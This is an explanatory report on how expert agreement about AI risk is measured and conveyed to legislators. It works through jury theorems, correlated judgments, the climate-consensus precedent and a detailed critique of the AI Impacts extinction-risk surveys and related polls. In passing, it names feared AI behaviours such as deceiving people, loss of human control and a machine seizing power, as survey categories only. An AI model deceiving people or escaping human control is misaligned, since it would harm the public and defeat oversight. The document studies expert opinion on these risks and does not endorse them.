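# How expert agreement on AI risk is measured and presented to legislators

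## What counts as expert agreement and how it reaches legislators

Expert agreement on AI risk is the extent to which people with relevant knowledge give the same answer to a question about the harm AI could do. Few legislators can settle the technical questions themselves, so they rely on reports of what experts think, and those reports conflict. One widely repeated claim is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. An investment firm has told the UK Parliament that AI models are no longer opaque, which would mean that researchers had already removed one of the main reasons for worry. These claims are hard to reconcile as descriptions of the same profession. To judge either one, a legislator has to know whose opinion it reports and how strongly agreement among those people suggests that they are right.

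### Who the experts are

No licence or degree defines an expert on AI risk, and at least five groups could reasonably be called experts. Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences know how the systems work, and pollsters can list them from the proceedings, but most of them do not study catastrophe. A computer-vision researcher may not have thought about extinction before filling in the questionnaire. Safety specialists have thought about it for years, but people who find the danger negligible seldom make a career of studying it, so a poll of safety specialists partly measures who chose to enter the field.

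Staff at AI companies see models before the public does, but they often cannot talk about them, and their salaries and shares may depend on which laws pass. Social scientists know about labour markets, elections, wars and regulators, which would be involved in much of the harm. Forecasters with good records know how to estimate the probability of uncertain events, but they mostly earned those records on questions that resolved within a few years, and forecasting to the end of the century is a different skill.

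Estimates of AI risk can differ by close to a factor of ten depending on which group is surveyed. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI specialists gave a median estimate of about 3% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, was about 0.4%. Someone can therefore make the risk sound frightening or reassuring by choosing which group to quote, without saying anything false.

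An expert population is the defined group whose opinion someone claims to know, for instance everyone who published at a named conference in a named year. The term "AI experts" is too vague to define one. The right population also depends on the question. Machine-learning researchers are qualified to judge whether engineers can make a model follow instructions reliably. But whether rival governments would hold back a dangerous model is a question about international relations, on which a computer scientist's view deserves little deference.

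### Consensus, majority and median

Consensus means that a large majority of an expert population, though not necessarily all of it, agrees on a stated proposition. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS and the vast majority dismiss them, but the philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that it would be odd to conclude that no consensus exists. He also calculates that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, they will almost never all accept it, but more than 90 of them nearly always will.

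A majority is much weaker than a consensus, since 51% of a profession can hold a view that the other 49% think is wrong. A median estimate is weaker still, because it may not be anyone's view. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the probability of catastrophe, and 45 say 1%, ten say 10% and 45 say 50%. The median is 10%, although only ten people gave that answer, and the mean is about 24%, which nobody gave. If all 100 said 10% instead, the median would be the same, even though the researchers would now agree completely. "At least half of researchers see a 10% chance or more" would be true in both cases.

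Advocates on opposing sides can also use the same median to support their case. If the median is 10%, one side can say that at least half of the answers were 10% or higher, and the other can say that at least half were 10% or lower.

### Routes to a legislator

An expert view can reach a legislature in several ways, and the main difference between them is who picks the experts.

In a survey, researchers define a population, invite its members and ask each of them the same question. Surveys are the only route that can measure how widespread a view is. A signed statement is a fixed text that people add their names to. It can show that a view has serious supporters, but it doesn't record who declined to sign, so a statement could have a thousand signatures even if nine tenths of the field had refused. Testimony is evidence that a witness gives to a committee in person. The committee's members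 and staff decide whom to invite, so agreement among witnesses may reflect those choices more than the views of the field.

In the UK Parliament, written evidence is a submission that a committee publishes under the submitter's name. Experts, companies and trade associations decide for themselves whether to submit it. For an assessment report, governments or an international body appoint a panel to review the research and write up what the research supports. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are the best-known model. Lobbying covers the meetings, briefings and campaigns that interested parties use to press for a result. Lobbyists often just name experts in a briefing note, and legislators may never learn which experts they left out.

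A claim can take several of these routes in turn, as when a survey figure appears in an open letter, a witness cites the letter, and a legislator cites the witness. Each step tends to drop a qualification, such as the response rate or the exact wording of the question, and the repetition can make one piece of evidence look like three.

### How a hundred experts can count for five

The classic argument for why the number of experts matters comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, the French philosopher who in 1785 worked out how often a jury's majority is right. *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (Siscoe, 2022) uses the example of jurors who each have a 60% chance of reaching the correct verdict. With three jurors, there are three ways for exactly two to be right, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4%, and one way for all three to be right, with probability 21.6%, so the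 majority is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 84.6% with 25 jurors and about 98% with 101.

The result assumes that jurors are competent and that they judge independently. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a 101-person jury will be wrong about 98% of the time. Claims about experts usually fail because the experts' judgments are not independent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why people who have never spoken to one another may still not be independent. Voters in a secret ballot may have no influence on each other but share witness reports, concepts, methods and working hypotheses. If the shared evidence is misleading, it misleads them all, so one person's error makes the next person's more likely. Adding more voters does not fix this. In the entry's more realistic version of the theorem, a very large group is right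 about as often as its shared evidence points to the right answer. If that evidence misleads three times in ten, ten thousand jurors will be wrong about three times in ten.

There is a standard formula for the loss. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The reasoning is short. The average of n independent estimates, each with variance v, has variance v/n. If every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger, namely v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the count of independent estimates that would give the same variance:

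effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 people with ρ = 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 5. For 1,000 people it is still about 5. The extra 900 signatures raise it by less than 0.2, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collected studies in which the correlations were far higher than 0.2. In one, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast the number of pages it would sell in a year. Their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60, which by the formula made them worth about 1.6 independent judges. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Some of this agreement may be due to good forecasters all tracking the truth, whereas the formula's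 discount should reflect only the correlation between their errors. Nobody can measure that correlation directly for human extinction, because there are no past outcomes to score, so the 0.2 is an illustration. But AI researchers read many of the same papers and test many of the same models, which makes a correlation of zero implausible.

The effective number describes the precision of an average. It does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which depends on how the judgments are related as well as how strongly. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a simple example in which there is a 0.2 probability that everyone copies a single signal, and otherwise they all judge independently. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.2. With Condorcet's 101 jurors, the majority would be right about 90% of the time (0.2 × 60% plus 0.8 × 98%), whereas a majority of five independent jurors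 would be right only 68% of the time.

Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence when advisers' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. This rises to about once in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2 in the underlying model, and to about once in 67 with a correlation of 0.5. These are synthetic panels, not real people, but the increase is large enough that a legislator who hears that a panel was unanimous has reason to ask whether its members relied on the same sources.

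### When agreement rests on knowledge

People can agree for reasons unconnected with the truth, and correlation is a statistical description of this social problem. Miller writes that a group may be lucky, share a bias, face misleading evidence, or deliberately present a united front. His example of the last is the 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

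He proposes that an outsider may infer knowledge from consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for the consensus. He gives three conditions that together make this likely, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is social calibration, which means that the parties share evidential standards, formal tools and a basic picture of what they are studying, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Miller contrasts this with the document from the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo. On the reading he cites, it won wide assent because each delegation could understand "family planning" and "reproductive rights" in its own way. Opinion polls have a similar problem, since respondents may interpret the same question differently and a pollster can change the level of agreement by rewording it.

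Miller's next condition is apparent consilience of evidence, meaning that varied lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion and nobody is suppressing evidence against it. If a thousand people simply follow a guru, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Miller allows experts to work together as long as their evidence is varied, because researchers who divide up a problem and criticise each other's results often do better than those who work alone.

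The last condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by both epidemiology and chemistry, but with every study funded by tobacco companies. The evidence looks varied, but the funding explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Diversity of employers, funders and backgrounds guards against such influences, including ones that no one has thought to look for.

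Consilience is the hardest of the three to satisfy for the largest claims about AI. No one has observed an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction, so the cases for and against expecting one rest on argument, analogy and experiments with present systems. More evidence is available on narrower questions, such as whether a given model helps an attacker break into a computer network.

Some philosophers doubt that consensus is much of a guide. Miriam Solomon, whose *Social Empiricism* (2001) Miller discusses at length, argues that scientists often converge because unrelated biases push the same way, and that dissent is usually healthier. In her view, a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical successes, which is rare. Stomach ulcers are a good example. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them. Several unrelated pressures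 sustained this error. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had little reason to promote a one-time antibiotic cure over a lifetime of antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria, made himself ill and cured himself with antibiotics. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

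Miller grants that this objection has force, which is why he asks for varied evidence and not just varied people. Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, also holds that consensus is neither sufficient nor necessary for presuming knowledge, but he is more optimistic that a large, mixed and uncoerced group will not agree by accident. The objection seems decisive against treating consensus as proof, but it is less damaging to a legislator who treats it as one clue. That legislator would otherwise have to rank the technical arguments unaided, and most legislators would do that worse than doctors in the 1960s did with ulcers.

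### The climate precedent

Climate scientists and their opponents argued over these questions long before AI researchers did. Several groups had tried to measure agreement among climate scientists before the best-known figure appeared. According to Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, the historian Naomi Oreskes found in 2004 that 75% of published studies supported the view that humans are causing global warming.

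The best-known figure for expert agreement is the 97% consensus that humans are causing global warming. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) took 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched the phrases "global climate change" or "global warming", and rated each one's position on whether humans are the cause. Of these, 66.4% took no position, 32.6% endorsed human causation, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The 97% figure counts only the roughly 4,000 abstracts that took a position, of which 97.1% endorsed human causation.

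Critics objected to the denominator, which included only papers that expressed a position. People who repeated the figure, sometimes including members of the team, tended to drop the words "expressing a position", and listeners heard that 97% of all climate papers, or of all climate scientists, had endorsed the claim. The complaint is fair about the reporting but much weaker about the finding, since a researcher writing about glaciers has no more need to restate the cause of warming than a cardiologist has to restate that blood circulates. The team also asked authors to rate their own papers. Fewer of these papers counted as neutral, and Cook and colleagues report that 97.2% of those that took a position endorsed the consensus.

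A better criticism is that the 97% includes papers that endorse a weaker claim than many people who quote the figure suppose. The IPCC's position is that humans have caused most of the recent warming. On Skeptical Science, the website that Cook founded, the team explains that it deliberately did not limit itself to definitions that quantify the human share, and that only two of its seven rating categories track the IPCC's "most". The figure is also a percentage of papers, so a prolific author counts many times.

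This did little harm to the conclusion, though opponents talked about the statistic's loose wording for years. The economist Richard Tol, who attacked the study's methods, wrote that he had very little reason to doubt the consensus. Gigafact (2025), a fact-checking service, cites a later review of 88,125 papers that found agreement above 99%.

The Oregon Petition, by contrast, created the appearance of mass dissent. The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine launched it in 1998, revived it in 2007, and eventually claimed that some 30,000 scientists had rejected the case for alarm about global warming. According to Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project*, signers needed only a bachelor's degree in science, which they certified themselves. The organisers sent the petition out with an article formatted to look like a paper in the *Proceedings of the National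 Academy of Sciences*. The Academy's council replied, in a statement that Snopes reproduces, that the petition had nothing to do with the Academy and did not reflect its expert reports. Pranksters also signed the petition. DeSmog, a campaign site, draws on a 1998 press report in its page *Oregon Petition*, which lists a "Dr. Halliwell", named after the Spice Girl, and quotes the organiser's admission that with thousands of signatures coming in there was "no way of filtering out a fake".

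Even if every name on the petition had been real, it would have been nearly worthless as a measure of opinion, because 30,000 people are a tiny fraction of the millions of Americans who hold a science degree. It was still politically useful. *Two Senators and three supposed climate experts repeat errors or lies* (2015), from the blog Scholars & Rogues, records members of Congress citing the petition in their official duties or campaigns, and accuses three witnesses of giving misleading testimony about it.

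Both sides evidently thought that legislators and voters respond to how many experts agree. According to Scientific American, Cook's theory was that people who learn of scientists' agreement on global warming will feel the threat more and start calling their representatives. Many Americans were unaware of that agreement. In a 2012 survey cited in a conference poster by Cook and colleagues, 57% either disagreed or did not know that most scientists agreed the planet was warming.

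Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested whether correcting people's estimates of scientific agreement changes their minds about climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports their online experiment with 10,527 people. Reading a short message about the consensus raised participants' estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial shift. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and their worry by about 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero. The message did not directly raise support for public action. The participants were members of the public, though, and legislators may use a consensus differently, to defend a vote they have already decided on.

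### Five tests

A view can be true even if the claim that experts agree on it fails every test below. The tests measure only how much the agreement should add to a legislator's confidence in that view. They apply equally to claims made by people who warn of AI risk and by people who play it down.

1. A known population. The claimant says who belongs to the group, how many of them the organisers asked and how many answered. The share of those invited who answer is the response rate. A low one does not sink a survey, but it leaves room for non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. Worried researchers may be keener to fill in a form about danger, or busy sceptics may bin it. The Oregon Petition fails outright, since nobody knows how many people saw it and declined.

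2. A precise proposition. All the experts have answered the same question, and it is specific enough for someone to be wrong about it. "AI poses serious risks" is too vague to pass, because a person worried about biased hiring software and a person worried about extinction can both sign it. The claimant must also report the proposition the experts actually answered, without upgrading "humans contribute to warming" to "humans cause most of it".

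3. Independent judgments. The experts reached their views at least partly by separate routes, from different evidence or through their own critical examination of it. Complete independence is neither possible nor desirable among people who read each other's work. The failures to look for are the guru's followers, the single study cited forty times, and amplification, which is whatever makes a view more visible without adding people who hold it independently.

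4. Dissent reported. The claimant gives the size of the minority and, where possible, its reasons. A figure of 80% with the other 20% described is more useful than a unanimous report whose authors settled their quarrels in private, as the geneticists did in 1956. For a signed statement this test is nearly always out of reach, because a list of names has no column for refusals.

5. Interests disclosed. The legislator can see who employs the experts, who funded the survey or letter, and who stands to gain. An interest does not show that anyone is mistaken. AI companies save money if the rules are light, and safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, so neither side gets to treat the other's funding as a refutation. But an undisclosed interest leaves the legislator in the position of Miller's reader before the news about the tobacco money.

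## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, first ran the survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. Many of the questions are about when machines will be able to do particular jobs, and only a few are about catastrophe.

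### Who answered

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences. It randomly divided these researchers between its own survey and one that other researchers were running, then emailed those whose addresses it could find. Of the about 4,271 people invited, 738 (17%) responded, some only in part.

The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), was much bigger. It added four venues: the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Grace and colleagues wrote to around 20,000 researchers, offered to pay them, and heard back from 2,778, or 15%. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same six venues again. It sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, about 10%, of which it kept 1,580 after removing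 people it had invited by mistake. The results weren't published until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio.

The surveys have a known population, which most claims about expert opinion lack, but it is narrower than "AI researchers". In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. The 2024 survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Both points are fair, but they apply to people who describe the respondents as the whole profession, not to Grace, who lists the venues.

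### Four questions about catastrophe

In one question, Grace asked every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that the median answer for the worst category was 5%, with 48% of respondents giving it at least 10% and another 25% putting it at zero.

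She later thought "extremely bad" was ambiguous, since some people might count a long depression. So in 2022 she added two questions that named the outcome. She asked some respondents how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and asked others about the same outcome arising from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 the team added a version of the "future AI advances" question limited to the next 100 years.

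| Outcome in the question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | At 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
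| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In both years, the median probability given for a catastrophe from losing control of AI was twice the median for a catastrophe from AI of any kind, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Grace attributes this to different people getting the two questions and to the median being close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2023 figures support her explanation. Answers tend to fall on round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or above. In 2023, 47% did so on the general question and 51% on the question about losing control. With samples of this size, that gap could plausibly be chance.

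The "half" figure depends on how the question was worded. In 2023, the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51% across four questions, and it reached half on only one.

The fall from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, on the question that everyone received, is too large to be explained by sampling error. The extra venues don't explain it either, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences answered much like the rest. Researchers may have become less worried, or the 2022 respondents may have been less typical. Either way, anyone who quoted the 48% after the 2023 results was using the older and smaller of the two samples.

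### From a survey answer to a slogan

*No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a critique from Warp News, cites two influential versions of the claim. Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the harms of technology, wrote on his website that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humanity will die out from its "inability to control AI". Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers give AI "at least a 10% chance of causing human ...". According to the critique, people were by then repeating the figure as fact at conferences and in podcasts.

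Harris's mention of control suggests he meant the question with 162 answers. The median answer was 10%, so his arithmetic is correct. Tegmark's version is harder to match to a survey question. The median was 5% on the 2022 question about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. He may have had in mind the 48% who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" effect, with extinction as the example.

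Both men turned "half of those who answered" into "half of AI researchers", and both left out disempowerment. The survey's wording also covers a world in which machines run everything and people live on as something like pets, which is not extinction. Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She adds that there is some evidence the fraction is low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. None of the four questions separates extinction from other outcomes, so the answers don't provide a probability for extinction alone.

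The same surveys could have been used to make an equally catchy slogan that plays down the danger. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that concerns about future AI risks are "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. "Most AI researchers think fears about AI are mostly misunderstanding" would be about as accurate as the slogan that caught on, and would leave out just as much. 58% of respondents also gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so many must have held both views.

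### What the non-responders could change

In 2022, 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded to its survey. Only 559 of the 738 respondents, or about 13% of everyone contacted, answered the long-run question, and 48% of those 559 gave a probability of 10% or more. The share of everyone contacted who would give 10% or more could therefore be anywhere from about 6%, if all the others would have answered below 10%, to about 93%, if they would all have answered 10% or more. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

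No one seriously believes either extreme. It is more useful to ask how lopsided the responses would have to be to change the picture. Suppose that researchers at 10% or more were k times as likely to answer as the others. If a share p of the answers is at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited is

true share = p / (p + k(1 − p))

If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as the rest, the 48% found among respondents would imply a true share of about 32%. Roughly 26% of the worried researchers would have answered, against 13% of the rest, which doesn't seem far-fetched. For the true share to be 10%, the worried would have to be about eight times as likely to answer, with about 80% of them responding and only 10% of everyone else. Worried researchers could also have been less likely to answer. If they were half as likely, the true share would be about 65%.

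So a moderate bias could turn "half" into "a third", but it takes an enormous one to turn it into "hardly anyone".

People who choose to engage with the topic can differ a great deal from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject an adapted version of the extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the question, the different population and the two years between the surveys.

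AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting respondents of that kind. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents $50 and sent repeated reminders. AI Impacts reports that about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages without answering a question, and extinction came up only on the third. Recognising the organisers doesn't seem to have affected participation much either. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its alarm about AI, and response rates barely changed. She admits that this was not a careful experiment.

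Her best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. When asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only about 10% of respondents called it a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. If enthusiasts had been raising the overall median, this group's median should have been lower.

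Grace's argument is a good defence of the 5% median, but the slogan is about the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more. A small shift would take that share below half, and the argument doesn't rule one out. It also says little about people who dislike the whole exercise. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024 Grace invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the twelve who did so mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of nearly twenty thousand are too few to estimate how common such objections are, but their answers show that Dietterich is not the only one to object.

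Other gaps in the sample bias the results in different directions. Women were 66% as likely to respond as the average invitee and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond and gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment.

### Which objections survive

The Warp News critique says that the slogan is based on a response rate of 4%, because 162 people answered the control question out of 4,271 invited. This is a mistake, because Grace assigned most questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short, so most of the 4,271 were never asked that one. Using a random subset makes the estimate noisier but not more biased. The noise still matters, because with 162 answers, a population split exactly in half could easily produce a result anywhere from 42% to 58%.

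Another complaint is that unworried people quit the survey partway through. Grace answers that 95% of respondents finished the 2023 survey, and that even if all the dropouts had been the least worried people, the median would still be 5%. That settles the matter for 2023, the survey Grace usually defends, but the critics are right about the 2022 survey, which produced the figure that Harris and Tegmark made famous. Only 73% of respondents finished it, and the 48% amounts to about 268 people. Depending on what the respondents who didn't answer would have said, the true share among all 738 could be anything from 36% to 61%, and that range doesn't account for people who ignored the invitation.

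Dietterich also objected that survey respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He is right about the question behind the 48% figure, since even people who think such machines are impossible had to say how they would turn out. But the three questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment don't include that assumption and refer only to AI advances or future AI systems. In 2023, a larger share of respondents gave answers of 10% or higher to those questions than to the one with the assumption, so the assumption doesn't seem to be what makes the numbers high.

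Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions specify no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. People can sensibly estimate a total risk without listing every cause, as insurers do with house fires, but his objection is stronger when the figure is used in politics. One researcher who answers 10% may be thinking of an engineered virus and another of a machine that seizes power. Those risks would call for different laws, so a legislator can learn from the survey that both researchers are worried, but not what they would want done.

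Critics have also questioned the survey's funding. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has taken money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has increasingly focused on existential risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, says that some people in AI are uncomfortable with that focus. The journal article discloses that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Grace argues that it would be weird to pay respondents $100,000 to reduce bias and then rig the answers to please a donor. That seems right, but a funder is more likely to influence which surveys are done at all. Someone with other priorities might have paid for four rounds of questions about discrimination.

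The most awkward objection, raised in a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, is that researchers may give survey answers that don't represent any probability they actually hold. The surveys' timeline results give this some support. In 2023, respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but for machines being able to do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Even for tasks alone, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put that milestone 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

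Grace and colleagues point out these inconsistencies. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. Grace replies that the effect had only been seen once, as far as she knew, and that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Her reply is reasonable and shows that the respondents don't think the risk is tiny, but it gives no reason to treat 10% as meaningfully different from 5% or 20%.

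It is harder to judge whether the respondents formed their views independently. They filled in the form separately, but most had not studied the subject closely, and some were probably repeating what they had heard. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk had appeared in the year before the October 2023 survey. That publicity cannot explain the 5% median, however, because Grace found the same median for extremely bad outcomes in 2016 and again in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

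### The 2024 survey

The claim fits the newest answers better than the older ones. Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the median for the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2023, about 47% of those who answered the same three versions gave at least 10%.

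It is now true that half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. But only about a tenth of the invitees responded, so the worst-case bounds on the share of all invitees who would give that answer have widened to roughly 4% and 96%. Journalists differ in how much of this they report. Portfolio explains the response rate in its article and warns that the sample does not represent all AI experts, but still says in the teaser that half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more. The Czech site SMARTmania gives the median in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and mentions in the next sentence that about a tenth of those contacted replied.

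The respondents' expected date for high-level machine intelligence also moved closer, from 2047 to 2042. In the 2016 survey it was 2061. Their expected date for the automation of every occupation moved forward to 2098, which is still 56 years after their date for high-level machine intelligence. The researchers cannot fully explain this gap.

Although respondents had become more worried, they disagreed about slowing down. Asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. The share who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed much more about safety research and nearer dangers. 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. Those figures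 are open to the same doubts about who responded, but unlike the 10% figure, they describe large majorities on a stated question.

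## Surveys that ask researchers about risk in other ways

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely an AI catastrophe is. In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked a larger group what worried them most about AI, and very few mentioned extinction. The two results are compatible because the researchers were asked different questions, but advocates can quote either result as if it refuted the other.

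### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found their respondents through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and identified 165,226 authors. They emailed a random sample of 99,516. This population is broader than the one AI Impacts surveyed because it includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects.

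O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. Respondents were not paid. The team accepts that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative, and nobody knows which way this biases the results.

One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, putting some answers in as many as three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk.

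O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The result does show that most researchers think first of something else. But every category is bound to look small when people name one thing and coders sort the answers into 51 categories. Only 4.5% of answers were about bias, 4.0% about privacy and 1.3% about the environment, but this doesn't mean that 95% of researchers are unconcerned about biased AI.

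The choice of categories also affects the result. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, whereas AI Impacts combined extinction with disempowerment and, in one version of its question, asked about loss of control. Together, the three categories would make up at most 8.4%, and less if some answers fell under more than one. That is still a small minority, but more than double the figure for existential risk alone.

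All of this is consistent with a median estimate of 5%. Suppose every researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of filling elections with convincing fakes. They would all say 5% if a pollster asked for the probability of extinction, but they might all say fakes if asked for their biggest worry. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 1% may worry about it most, because it would be so much worse than other harms.

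*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found such a gap within a single panel of 272 specialists in AI risk, who were asked both kinds of question. Panellists with relevant expertise gave "dangerous capabilities", such as an AI's ability to deceive people or design weapons, an average 21.5% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. Yet when the whole panel picked the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most, only 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. If they had picked at random, about 12.5% would have included any given risk.

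The same person can give different answers to two questions about chance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have one on each of three others. If the question is how confident you should be that a star will come up, one in six is reasonable, since you know of only one star. If the question is whether a star could come up, four in six is reasonable, since as many as four sides may have one. The difference comes from ignorance about the die, and CSET argues that ignorance is also the main kind of uncertainty in AI risk. A researcher who writes "5%" could mean either kind of number.

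Advocates may also quote the UCL finding that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% think the risks are greater. But optimism and worry often go together. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

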